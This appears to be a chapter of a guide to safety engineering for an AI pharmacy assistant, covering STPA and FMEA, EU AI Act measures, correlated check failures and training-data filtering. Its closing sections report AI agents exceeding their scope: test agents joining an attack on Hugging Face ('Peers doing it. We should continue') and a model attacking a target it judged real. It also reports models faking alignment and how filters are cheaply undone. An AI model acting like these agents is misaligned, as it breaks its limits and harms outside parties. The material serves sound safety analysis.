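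The analyst next works out who or what gives commands, and what information each needs to give the right ones. The table lists them from most to least authority.

| Controller | Commands | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist | Approves, changes or stops an order | Current prescription; past orders; warnings |
| Customer | Confirms or cancels an order; starts or ends a monthly repeat | A screen with the medicine and quantity; order status |
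| Assistant (the model) | Drafts an order for the screen | The customer's words; the list of prescriptions |
| Order service (ordinary software) | Sends an order to the dispensary, once or every month | The confirmation; the prescription in force; the dispensary's receipt |

Every controller also has a process model, meaning its picture of the situation. The customer's model is a belief, such as "I have already ordered these", and the order service's is a database record. Many accidents begin when this model no longer matches the facts.

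Filling in the table can reveal gaps in the design before any further analysis. For example, the team may be unable to say how the order service gets the update when a doctor changes a prescription.

### Unsafe control actions

For every command, the analyst asks how giving it, or failing to give it, could lead to a hazard. There are four ways: the controller does not give the command, gives it when it should not, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or too late. The next table applies them to the order service's command to send an order.

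| Way of being unsafe | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The order service does not send a confirmed order for a blood thinner when the customer has three days of tablets left | H2 |
| Given wrongly | The order service sends a second order when the customer has confirmed only one | H1 |
| Wrong time | The order service sends an order before it receives the dose change that the doctor made that morning | H1 |
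| Wrong duration | The order service keeps sending monthly orders after the doctor has ended the treatment | H1 |

Each entry lists the controller, the type of error, the command, the circumstances and the hazard. The circumstances matter most because the function exists to send orders, so an entry is useful only if it specifies when sending one is dangerous.

Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to keep entries like the second order, even though a team will be tempted to leave it out because a pharmacist would notice it. STPA assumes the worst case, which here is a busy pharmacist who mistakes the two boxes for a holiday supply. The team would also want to prevent the second order even if the pharmacist always caught it.

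The last row applies only to commands that continue over time, so it covers a monthly repeat but not a single order. This case shows a weakness in the requirement that the customer confirm every order on a screen. If a customer sets up a monthly repeat in January, it is unclear whether that tap confirms the box that arrives in July, and an engineer and a pharmacist could easily read the requirement differently.

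The same questions apply when a person is in crisis and the command is to hand the conversation to a human. The assistant might never hand over, might do so only after answering a question about a lethal quantity, or might take the conversation back after one message. Handing over every customer who mentions being tired of taking their tablets would also be unsafe, because it would leave no staff free to help a person in crisis.

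### Loss scenarios and written constraints

The last step asks why each unsafe action would happen. It also asks how a correct command could fail to have its effect.

The lost connection could cause the second order. The dispensary receives the first order, but its confirmation never reaches the app, so the app sends the request again and the order service treats it as new. Every part has followed its specification, as the ferries and the cars did.

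The order at the old dose has a different cause. The doctor changes the prescription at ten in the morning and the order leaves at noon, but the pharmacy's copy updates only overnight. In another scenario, the order service works correctly on Saturday and the dispensary's printer prints the order, but nobody looks at the printer until Monday, and the customer on blood thinners runs out on Sunday.

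Beginners often get stuck at this step because it relies on imagination. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal structure for the scenarios, partly so that reviewers can check for gaps.

The team then writes what it has learned as constraints on the design:

1. One confirmation leads to at most one delivery, however often the app sends the request. (H1)
2. No order leaves at a dose other than the one on the prescription in force at that moment. (H1)
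3. A monthly repeat ends when the prescription ends, and the customer confirms it again whenever the drug, strength or quantity changes. (H1)
4. If a confirmed order for a medicine on the critical list has not left within 24 hours, a pharmacist and the customer both know about it. (H2)
5. If the order service cannot establish which prescription is in force, it holds the order and alerts a pharmacist. (H1, H2)

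The product could fail to meet any of these constraints, and each constraint traces back to a hazard and a loss. All but the last avoid prescribing a solution. The engineers might meet the first by giving every confirmation screen its own number and ignoring repeats of that number, but they can decide that later, when they choose which kinds of measure to try first. The third constraint settles the question about July.

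The fifth includes an alert because holding an order guards against H1 but makes H2 more likely. A team that analysed only wrong orders might have added the hold without the alert and left a customer without blood thinners.

### Going component by component

The older and more common method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), starts from the parts of a system. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) describes five steps. The analyst divides the system into components, writes down what each is for, and lists the ways it could fail, with causes and effects. The analyst then scores each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, probability and detectability, and multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number from 1 to 125. Finally, the team designs measures, giving priority to the failures with the highest numbers.

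For the pharmacy, one row might cover the leaflet search, which could return the leaflet for a drug with a similar name and so show the customer a wrong dose. If this fault scores 5 for severity, 2 for probability and 4 for detectability (higher means harder to notice), its priority number is 5 × 2 × 4 = 40. A crash of the order service might score 3 × 3 × 1 = 9, with detectability at 1 because customers would notice at once.

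The detectability scale is easy to get backwards. In the scale that Sulaman and colleagues print, 5 means that existing checks will very probably catch the fault, so easily caught faults would move up the list. Multiplying the scores also treats them as if they were quantities. A rare but fatal fault that scores 5 for severity, 1 for frequency and 4 for detectability gets a total of 20, the same as a frequent nuisance that scores 2, 5 and 2.

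FMEA could find the duplicate order if the analyst wrote a row for the phone network, entered "loses the receipt" as a failure and followed the effects through the app and the order service. But nothing in FMEA prompts the analyst to do that, whereas STPA includes a question about commands given when they should not be. FMEA would have more difficulty finding the old dose, because the update runs overnight as designed and so has not failed.

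### How many hazards each method finds

Leveson and Thomas write that their own method, STPA, found everything the older methods found and more, at much lower cost, in all the comparisons they know of. Independent evidence is less favorable to STPA.

Sulaman and colleagues applied both methods to the same collision avoidance system, which warns a driver of an obstacle and then brakes. By their count, both methods found 13 of the hazards, STPA alone found nine and FMEA alone found eight. In their table of matching hazards, however, two of STPA's hazards each correspond to two of FMEA's, so 11 of STPA's 22 hazards had a match and 11 did not. On either count, STPA missed eight hazards that FMEA found.

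STPA gave more detailed causes, especially for communication errors such as delayed signals. FMEA ranked its findings, which STPA has no step for. Neither method found a hazard from human error, perhaps because the driver has little to do in that system. The researchers call their comparison qualitative, and one group's analysis of one system cannot establish which method finds more in general, though it does disprove the claim that STPA always finds everything.

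In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis using 21 students in three groups of seven. Fault tree analysis starts from an accident and works back through the combinations of events that could cause it. The students analysed train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. They produced more distinct software safety requirements with STPA than with the other two methods, but they also took longer, which contradicts the claim about cost, at least for beginners. They rated the three methods about equally easy to use. However, counting requirements does not show which of them mattered, and experienced engineers might have done better with the methods they knew.

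STPA also compared well with functional hazard analysis, which examines what happens when each of a system's functions goes wrong. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* concludes that STPA is the better choice for systems with several interacting, software-heavy parts.

This is a reasonable case for the pharmacy to start with STPA, since most of the reorder hazards come from interactions between the parts. The pharmacy could then run a short FMEA on the few components whose failure would hurt someone, such as the leaflet search. The collision study suggests that FMEA would add to the STPA results, and its scores would help the team decide what to fix first.

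### Applications to frontier AI

Developers of the most capable, or "frontier", models publish safety frameworks that mention workshops and expert forecasts as ways to find risks. Simon Mylius reviewed these frameworks and found that none described a systematic method of hazard analysis. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) tried one such method, STPA, on a published safety argument for an AI agent working inside an AI company. The trial was deliberately small, following one loss out of six, one hazard out of 18 and four unsafe control actions.

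Even so, it found causes that the safety argument had not dealt with. Some were technical, such as a command that fails with no check to reveal it, and others were organisational, such as staff who recognise a problem but delay a shutdown because the work is urgent. The argument was not meant to be exhaustive, and Mylius does not claim that only STPA could have found these causes.

Mylius also answers the complaint that the method takes too much work. At Google, two engineers working part-time for five months used STPA to study the reliability of one of the company's services. They found defects and judged that catching them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is encouraging, but the engineers were not neutral judges of a method they had just spent five months on.

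In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to a generic AI developer they constructed from public documents. They did not use FMEA because it examines parts one by one. Using STPA, they identified eight hazards. In their most detailed example, the safety team is too late in ordering an AI agent to stop because the approval takes time or the warning is waiting in a queue.

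One of the other methods is to read published frameworks as if they were an early design. This revealed a simpler problem. Four important commands, including pausing a deployment and reporting an incident, had no named owner. The documents named someone who could widen a deployment but nobody who could narrow it. The developers may well have people with this authority and not mention them. A pharmacy chain can quickly check for the same gap by asking who is allowed to switch off reordering on a Sunday.

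Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts would have drawn a different control structure and found different hazards. They call their results exploratory and do not rank them, because they had no data on how often anything happens. Neither they nor Mylius ran FMEA on the same system, so the figures on how many hazards each method finds still come from studies of cars, trains and aircraft.

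### How the analysis goes wrong

Teams most often waste a hazard analysis by doing it late. Leveson and Thomas recommend starting at the concept stage, when the control structure may be just one controller, one command and one thing to control. The pharmacy could do a first analysis of reordering in an afternoon, and might decide to drop monthly repeats. If it waits until a month before launch, the repeats will already be in the advertisements and the team will look for reasons to keep them. A late analysis can still find faults, but the remedies tend to be warnings and monitoring.

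Another mistake is to list hazards without turning them into requirements. Many risk registers contain an entry such as "the model may give inaccurate information", with a colour rating beside it. This names a cause but not the state to be prevented, so engineers cannot build anything from it. If the entry instead read "no dose reaches a customer unless it appears in the current leaflet for that drug and strength", engineers would know what to build and testers would know what to try.

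Ready-made lists also cannot include hazards specific to one workplace, such as a printer that nobody checks on a Sunday. The list that Schnitzer and colleagues compiled helps a team remember problems it might overlook, such as data that slowly stops resembling reality. They intend developers to work through it during development rather than at the end. But their initial list mainly covers neural networks in one industrial setting.

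Hazards are hardest to find in a system whose behaviour nobody can enumerate. STPA works for the order service because it has one command and a manageable number of circumstances. The assistant also answers questions, and its possible replies are too many to list in a table. An analyst can write "states a dose that is too high for this customer", but whether a dose is too high depends on age, weight, kidney function and everything else the customer takes. The analysis therefore shows where the danger is but not which conversations will produce it.

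Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) note in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that traditional methods suit systems that behave predictably and do not learn. They wrote prompts to help STPA analysts think of causes specific to AI, but only for the simple arrangement of one controller and one process. They leave out systems with several AI agents and systems that modify themselves, whose behaviour is hardest to list.

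Designers can do something about this because they decide which commands exist. If the assistant can only draft an order, show a leaflet or call a pharmacist, the team can ask the four questions about each command. The team can't do that if the assistant can write its own instructions to the ordering system, because the number of possible commands is then unlimited.

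## Choosing measures in the right order

No dose may reach a customer unless it appears in the current leaflet. The pharmacy chain could meet this requirement by stopping the model from writing doses, having a pharmacist check each one, or telling customers to check for themselves. Engineers in older industries try these kinds of measures in a fixed order, because some are much more dependable than others.

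### Design, protection, information

According to *Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Schuett, 2023), ISO/IEC Guide 51 lists inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. European law makes this order binding for some products. The 2023 Machinery Regulation, as reproduced on the compliance website Certifico, requires manufacturers to apply these principles "in the order given", and the rules for medical devices rank the same three steps.

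Each step is weaker than the one before because it depends more on people. Once the garden pond is filled in, nobody has to do anything more, while a fence needs someone to maintain it and keep the gate shut. A "Deep water" sign works only if people see it, understand it and act on it, so it won't protect a four-year-old who can't read.

Designers usually need more than one measure. A manufacturer that has designed out most of a hazard still fits a guard against the rest and explains the remaining risk in the manual. Designers use the order to decide what to try first, so that a cheap measure does not replace a better one.

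### What Article 9(5) requires

The AI Act's list of measures is in Article 9, which covers risk management for high-risk systems. Paragraph 5, in the text that the AI Act Explorer reproduces, starts with the result. Providers must bring the residual risk of each hazard, and the overall residual risk, to a level "judged to be acceptable". They must also ensure:

- (a) elimination or reduction of risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development
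- (b) "where appropriate", mitigation and control measures for "risks that cannot be eliminated"
- (c) the information that the Act requires and, where appropriate, training for deployers, the organisations that use the system

The list in Article 9 of the EU AI Act has no equivalent of "in the order given". *Risk Management for High-risk AI Systems* (2026), from the German engineering association VDE, concludes that Article 9 therefore sets no priority among measures and that standards such as EN 18228 supply one. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, reads the same paragraph as a hierarchy, in which providers first reduce risk by design as far as they can, then use controls or warnings for the remaining risk.

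Schuett analysed the Commission's original proposal, which had a similar list in paragraph 4. On Schuett's reading, the measures resemble the three steps in Guide 51, and a provider can judge a risk acceptable only after carrying out every step to the required standard. A provider would therefore have to make a feasible redesign even if a filter had already made the risk small.

VDE is right that the Article does not explicitly rank the measures, but (b) covers only "risks that cannot be eliminated", so a provider has to consider elimination before it knows what (b) applies to. Point (c) has no such condition, so the provider must give the information whatever else it has done. Giving it does not fulfil the duty in (a), so a provider that issues a warning instead of making a feasible design change would probably breach the Article even if the list has no order.

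"Technically feasible" is harder to interpret. The chain could prevent every wrong dose by refusing to discuss doses, but the Act can hardly require every medicines assistant to do that. Teichmann connects the phrase to the rule that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a provider stop when a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Point (a) does not mention cost, but paragraph 3 limits the Article to risks that providers can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate, and paragraph 4 calls for "an appropriate balance", so some weighing of costs seems defensible.

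The standard may eventually settle the order in which to choose measures. CEN-CENELEC's draft has a clause headed "Hierarchy of risk control", but the text can still change. Germany's public consultation on the draft closed only on 11 November 2026.

Even if the order were settled, a problem specific to AI would remain. In Schuett's example of a language model that produces toxic text, fine-tuning (training the model further) is the design measure and a safety filter is the protective measure. This fits the Act, because (a) covers reduction as well as elimination. But fine-tuning usually makes a bad output rarer, not impossible, and nobody can work out from the design how much rarer. A few lines of ordinary code that block any dose missing from the leaflet may be far more reliable, although they count only as a safeguard. The chain should therefore include a check, for each design measure,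 of whether the bad output can still occur. If it can, the measure is not an inherently safe design and needs another measure to back it up.

### The wrong dose, one step at a time

The table applies the order to wrong doses.

| Step | Measure | What can still go wrong | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The app copies dose text from the approved leaflet, and the model only chooses the leaflet | The model picks the wrong leaflet, or the customer misreads the right one | No answer where the leaflet has none; no allowance for kidney disease or unusual combinations of medicines |
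| Protective measure | A pharmacist approves each dose before the customer sees it | A tired pharmacist approves a wrong dose | A wait, perhaps until morning; many hours of staff time |
| Information | A line under each answer tells customers to check the dose with a pharmacist | Customers stop reading the line | Almost none |

Copying the dose from the leaflet prevents the model from inventing one. But suppose leaflets answer the question in only 70% of the 200,000 monthly conversations about doses. Customers in the other 60,000 conversations would get no answer, and they would probably include many of those with the most complicated needs.

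Pharmacists could answer the questions that the leaflets cannot, and starting with the design makes this protective measure much more affordable. At two minutes each, checking all 200,000 conversations would take about 6,700 hours a month, or 44 full-time pharmacists working 150 hours each. Checking only the 60,000 that the leaflets cannot answer would take 2,000 hours, or about 13 pharmacists.

The warning costs almost nothing, so a team in a hurry is likely to choose it. If the chain keeps to its limit of about eight wrong doses a month, roughly 24,000 warnings will appear under correct doses for every one under a wrong dose. Customers will quickly learn to ignore them. They are more likely to heed a rare, specific warning, such as one that appears only for a tablet that people must take weekly instead of daily.

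A warning is most suspect when it asks the user to do something the product could do itself. Suppose the team discovers that orders can go out with an old dose and adds "Please check that this is your current dose" to the confirmation screen. The customer may not know that the doctor changed the dose that morning, but the order service could look it up.

### Two checks that miss the same errors

Suppose the chain adds an automatic check to the pharmacist's, and each of them misses 10% of wrong doses. If the misses are independent, both checks miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the errors. But they may rely on the same out-of-date leaflet. If a fifth of each check's misses come from this shared cause, it defeats both checks for 2% of errors, and each check separately misses another 8%. Together they miss about

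0.02 + 0.08² = 0.0264,

or 2.6% of the errors, more than two and a half times what independence predicts.

The shared cause accounts for three-quarters of that figure. A third check with the same weakness would lower it only to about 2.05%, and adding more checks like it could never bring it below 2%. Keeping the leaflets more up to date, so that the shared cause makes the checks fail half as often, would lower the two-check figure to about 1.6%.

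*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider and its underground experiments, makes the same point about protective barriers. When independent failures are rare, even a small shared cause can dominate the overall chance of failure. The paper recommends barriers that rely on different measurements, technologies, signal paths or power supplies. For example, engineers can detect a cooling failure from the flow, the pressure or the temperature. The pharmacy could similarly check a dose against the leaflet and then separately against the customer's prescription.

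The overlap between AI checks can be large. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested checks that approve or block an AI agent's actions, using 560 actions that they should have blocked. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of these actions, and 5.2% were missed by both. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed only about 1.1%. The formula above gives the 5.2% figure if nearly half of each judge's misses have a shared cause. That cause need not be a flaw in the judges, because some cases are hard for any judge.

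Yang got a much better result by pairing one of those judges with 174 fixed rules that match patterns in text. The rules alone missed 13.4%, more than either judge, but the pair missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Replacing one judge with another company's model helped little. Adding rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate by up to a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that any panel of three judges had let through. How well a check performs alone is therefore a poor guide to how much it adds to other checks.

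The rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a field they were not written for. Yang found no sign of overlap between the rules and the judges but could not show that they were independent.

Other studies suggest that buying a second model from another company gives less protection than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between two kinds of AI judge.

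Still, imperfect layers can be worth having. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 people independently write the same program and found that the programs often failed on the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI. Out of a million inputs, 429 made at least two programs fail, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Yet letting three programs vote cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. If the programs had failed independently at the same average rate, voting would have cut it to fewer than one, so multiplying the failure rates would have greatly overstated the benefit.

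Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. If the pharmacy's rule on monthly repeats had been ambiguous, two teams could have built separate checks that both let through the same unconfirmed order.

The overlap is likely to be worst when one model does several jobs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns of this in software that is built, defended and tested by the same kind of model. If the pharmacy's model reviews its own answers, it may give a dose that it learned wrongly and then approve it. A human check can lose independence too. Teichmann gives the example of a busy doctor who relies too much on an AI's suggestion. A pharmacist who sees the model's draft before looking at the leaflet could do the same.

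### Whether AI safety techniques fail together

Developers of frontier models often describe their approach as defence in depth, meaning they use several protections so that the system stays safe if some fail. In the preprint *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) argue that the effectiveness of this approach depends heavily on whether the protections fail together. If ten techniques each have a one in ten chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion when their failures are independent, but one in ten when they are perfectly correlated.

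Dung and Mai took seven alignment techniques, which aim to make AI systems behave as people intend, and seven conditions that might defeat them. They then argued, case by case, which conditions threaten which techniques. Three of the techniques fit easily into current training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. A variant uses AI raters. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. All three are vulnerable to these five conditions:

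- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- A model learns early in its development to fake good behaviour.
- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, produces bad behaviour in many other areas.
- Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it.
- Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

Other techniques overlap less. Dung and Mai suggest combining debate, in which two AIs argue before a human judge, with representation engineering, which changes how a model represents concepts internally. By their analysis, the pair covers almost every condition except good behaviour failing to carry over, which threatens six of the seven techniques. They also see promise in systems built to explain the world without pursuing goals, but expect these to be much less capable for the foreseeable future.

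The argument is a good reason not to count three similar training methods as three layers. It does not establish how often the methods would fail together, because two techniques can be vulnerable to the same condition without both failing when it occurs. The scoring is also a matter of judgement. Dung and Mai acknowledge in the text that AIs might deceive people or collude under a technique called iterated amplification, but their summary table marks the technique as free of both problems. They call their analysis exploratory and leave out monitoring and safety testing, which they consider promising additional layers because these work so differently. The preprint therefore does not show that a developer's whole set of safeguards would fail together.

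In a discussion of *Plans to build AGI with nuclear reactor like safety lack*, an article about the preprint, a commenter argued that studying correlations is not enough because an intelligent adversary can make normally unrelated failures happen at the same time. The article's author accepted this criticism. *The solution to alignment is many not one* (2023) had already raised the problem and answered that a hostile AI would not know exactly which defences it faced. That answer depends on secrecy, which is hard to rely on when developers publish so much about their safeguards.

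The objection is right about measured miss rates, which describe ordinary errors. Yang tested the checks without an attacker who adapts to them, and gives the same warning. But the choice of layers still matters. A pharmacy customer who wants strong painkillers two weeks early can keep rewording the request until it gets past two AI checks. If the order service also compares the date with the last order, rewording the request won't change the result.

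### Measures that create new hazards

Layering checks reduces missed errors but adds false alarms, because a wrong dose gets through only if every check misses it, while any one check can stop a correct answer. If two independent checks each wrongly stop 5% of correct answers, together they stop nearly 10%, or almost 20,000 of the 200,000 dose conversations each month.

Refusing to answer can also cause harm outside the product. Suppose the chain refuses the 60,000 questions a month that leaflets cannot answer and offers no pharmacist. If one in 100 of those customers guesses a dose, and one guess in ten is wrong, 60 people a month take a wrong dose. If the model answered instead and got one in 1,000 wrong, 60 people would read a wrong dose, but only about one would take it, assuming as before that one in 50 acts on a wrong answer. These figures are invented, and different ones could reverse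 the result. But a design that removes a hazard from the app may leave customers facing it at home, where the chain's tests and monitoring will not find it.

The team therefore has to repeat the hazard analysis for each measure it adds. A pharmacist's approval is a new command, so under STPA the team has to check its timing, just as it would for an order. The approval could come after the customer has given up waiting and guessed the dose. If the same pharmacists also take over conversations with people in crisis, 2,000 hours of dose checks a month could leave someone who is thinking of suicide waiting while a pharmacist answers a question about cough syrup.

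## Measures in the training data and the model

Pharmacists would have fewer doses to check if the model made fewer dangerous mistakes. Its developer can train it to withhold some information, or can keep certain material out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

A developer can train a model to decline when someone asks how to turn cold tablets into an illegal stimulant. But if the training data included the relevant chemistry, that knowledge is still in the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, and a cleverly worded request or a little more training may bring it out. Leaving the chemistry out of the training data means there is nothing to bring out. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism published at the US military academy West Point, also distinguishes between having dangerous knowledge and handing it over, and advises readers to assume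 that all frontier models will eventually have the knowledge.

Ignorance is therefore closer to inherently safe design than refusal is, provided the developer can achieve it.

### Removing a subject from the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, some of them on data without biology that could help someone make a weapon. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (weights) and trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers used a public set of fairly harmless questions as a proxy for the dangerous knowledge.

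The filter first flags any training document that contains two or more terms from a list, which another model extracted from 24,453 documents on the subject. A classifier, a small model trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, then checks the flagged documents and clears the harmless ones. Filtering used 0.83% as much computing as training. The strong version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. A weaker version used the classifier only in the final phase, where it reduced the share of documents removed from 9.36% to 4.96%.

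Multiple-choice tests can overstate a model's knowledge. On the public question set, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing scores 25%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also built a harder test in which the model never sees the options side by side, and the filtered models scored about the same as random guessing on it. The researchers found no loss in the filtered models' general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

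The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on 305 million tokens of text about the removed subject. The training ran for 10,000 steps, each adjusting the model's weights once. Earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps. For comparison, the researchers also attacked models protected by circuit breaking, which leaves the training data unchanged and later trains the model to scramble its own processing of harmful text.

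| Attack | Circuit breaking | Filtered training data |
|---|---|---|
| Sixteen solved examples in the prompt | Holds up better | Holds up less well, but better than no safeguard |
| More training on ordinary encyclopedia text | Soon fails | Unaffected |
| More training on the removed subject | Fails more than ten times sooner | Resists for up to 10,000 steps |
| A passage containing the answer in the prompt | Resists | Answers well |
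| More training and the passage together | Fails | Fails |

The fourth row shows the main limit of filtering. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstract. A filtered model that can search the web may therefore find what its developer removed. The researchers note that a person with the same search tool could read the page directly, so the model may add little in that case.

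Filtering and circuit breaking have different weaknesses, and combining them gave the best results overall, but no combination withstood the attack in the last row. The team also replaced the removed material with deliberately false biology, which often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous subject, perhaps because even false biology made them better at guessing.

The encyclopedia row should worry the pharmacy chain most, because the chain trains its supplier's model further. Harmless training on pharmacy questions could unintentionally weaken the safeguards that the supplier added at the end of training. The chain therefore has to repeat the supplier's safety tests on its own version of the model.

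### How hard the filter is to undo

The attack in *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million tokens, which was long by the standards of earlier research but only about 1/1,800 of the models' training data. O'Brien and colleagues concede that the amount is not large in absolute terms. They expect good data to be harder to get, since the documents and test questions they borrowed cost more than $200,000 to make.

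Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, later studied how the effect of filtering changes with model size. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and filtered medical content from the training data, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their best method hid individual medical words and gave the model no practice at predicting them. The largest model trained this way predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. When they dropped whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. By this measure, both methods worked better on larger models.

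If a pharmacy's model had never learned any doses, it could not recite an outdated one from memory, but it could still read the right one from a leaflet. However, a model with no medical knowledge might not understand the question. On common health questions, Rathi and Radford's filtered models gave answers that were four times less relevant and coherent than the unfiltered model's, and ten times less correct. A pharmacy chain that wanted this design would probably have to remove only the doses and keep the rest of medicine, which is much more selective than the filtering in these studies.

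In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found the same effect of size in models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but both improved equally on other proteins.

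But Maiwald and colleagues restored the lost ability for at most about $80 of computing, even in the largest model, given the removed data. They estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 on the same condition. The cost rises with the size of the model but is still too low to stop anyone who has the data and the skill. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) adds a theoretical argument that even complete removal of the data does not determine how fast a model can relearn it. To make relearning harder, *DETER* (2026) combines filtering with a training signal that pushes the model away from the subject. This has so far been tried in small models, again with medicine as the stand-in.

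How much this matters depends on who can access the weights. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for download. The pharmacy's customers can only type into an app, so the concern with them is attacks through the prompt.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI used data removal on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a commercial model with nearly 3 trillion parameters, more than 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. The company planned to publish the model's weights and did not want them to make freely available AI more capable of cyberattacks. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), Moonshot removed cyber-related material from both the training text and the practice tasks, but kept the model's general coding skills.

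Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results of Moonshot's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3% of the tasks. A version of the new model trained without the cuts solved 90.5%, and the released version solved 81%. The share of unsolved tasks doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released version kept 83% of the uncut version's improvement over K3.

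The drop may be so small partly because the cuts came late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training added. If Moonshot did not repeat K3's original training, the new model still contains whatever K3 learned about hacking. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, removed material on their subject from the data before training began.

Hacking knowledge may also be harder to remove than biology knowledge, because facts about a pathogen come from a small set of documents, while finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing one. Even if a developer removes the hacking manuals, a model trained to be an excellent programmer may work out much of their contents for itself. Moonshot's figures cannot separate this explanation from the late start, because they compare two versions of one model on one in-house test. Retraining the base model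 without the material would be much more informative but would cost much more.

The released model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is good at attacking computer networks. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran it against simulated company networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that on three new networks it matched Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June under restricted access, though neither model finished the hardest one. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack cost about $42.

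Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid pushing the frontier of cyber capability with open weights, which is narrower than making the model harmless. It may well have met that aim, since by its own account the model remains behind the best closed ones. But a buyer would be badly wrong to assume that a model with hacking data removed cannot hack. The 81% is a better guide to what the model can still do than the 9.5-point drop.

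### Character and refusals

Kimi's willingness to attempt every task is a matter of behaviour rather than knowledge. Developers shape behaviour mainly after the first round of training, by showing the model examples of good conduct and rewarding it for following them. They have to decide which requests it declines and how, as well as more general traits, such as whether it says when it is unsure and whether it stops when it seems to have gone beyond its instructions. The pharmacy has to make some of these design decisions itself, such as whether the assistant should refuse to discuss changing a prescribed dose or explain why the customer needs a doctor for that. Tone also matters for safety. The *International AI Safety Report* found that tuning models to sound warm can make them less accurate.

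Filtering is a poor substitute for this kind of training. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies that removed toxic and other harmful text from the training data. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. A model may need to have seen abuse to recognise and resist it. The researchers suggest that removing documents works for precise facts because few documents contain them, while a tendency such as rudeness needs no precise knowledge and can emerge from almost anything. This hypothesis fits the evidence so far, including a result that surprised Rathi and Radford. Their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one, even though knowing no medicine might be expected to make this harder.

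So a developer can reasonably filter out facts and train for conduct, but nobody can tell in advance how far that training will carry over to situations it did not include. *AI Safety* (Lu and Bengio, 2026) describes several cases from that year. In one, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models. One agent noted in its reasoning that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then continued, "Peers doing it. We should continue." The agent could recognise the limit but lacked a reliable tendency to respect it.

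Two incidents involving Anthropic's models are more encouraging. A configuration error had connected some hacking exercises to the real internet, although the instructions said there was no connection. An older model concluded that its target was probably real and carried on, while a newer model in a separate incident came to the same conclusion and stopped. Better training might explain the difference, but two incidents with different targets are very weak evidence for that, and it would be unwise to design a product that relies on the next model stopping too. Lu and Bengio also want limits on the model's tools and permissions, whatever its character.

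### A predictor without goals

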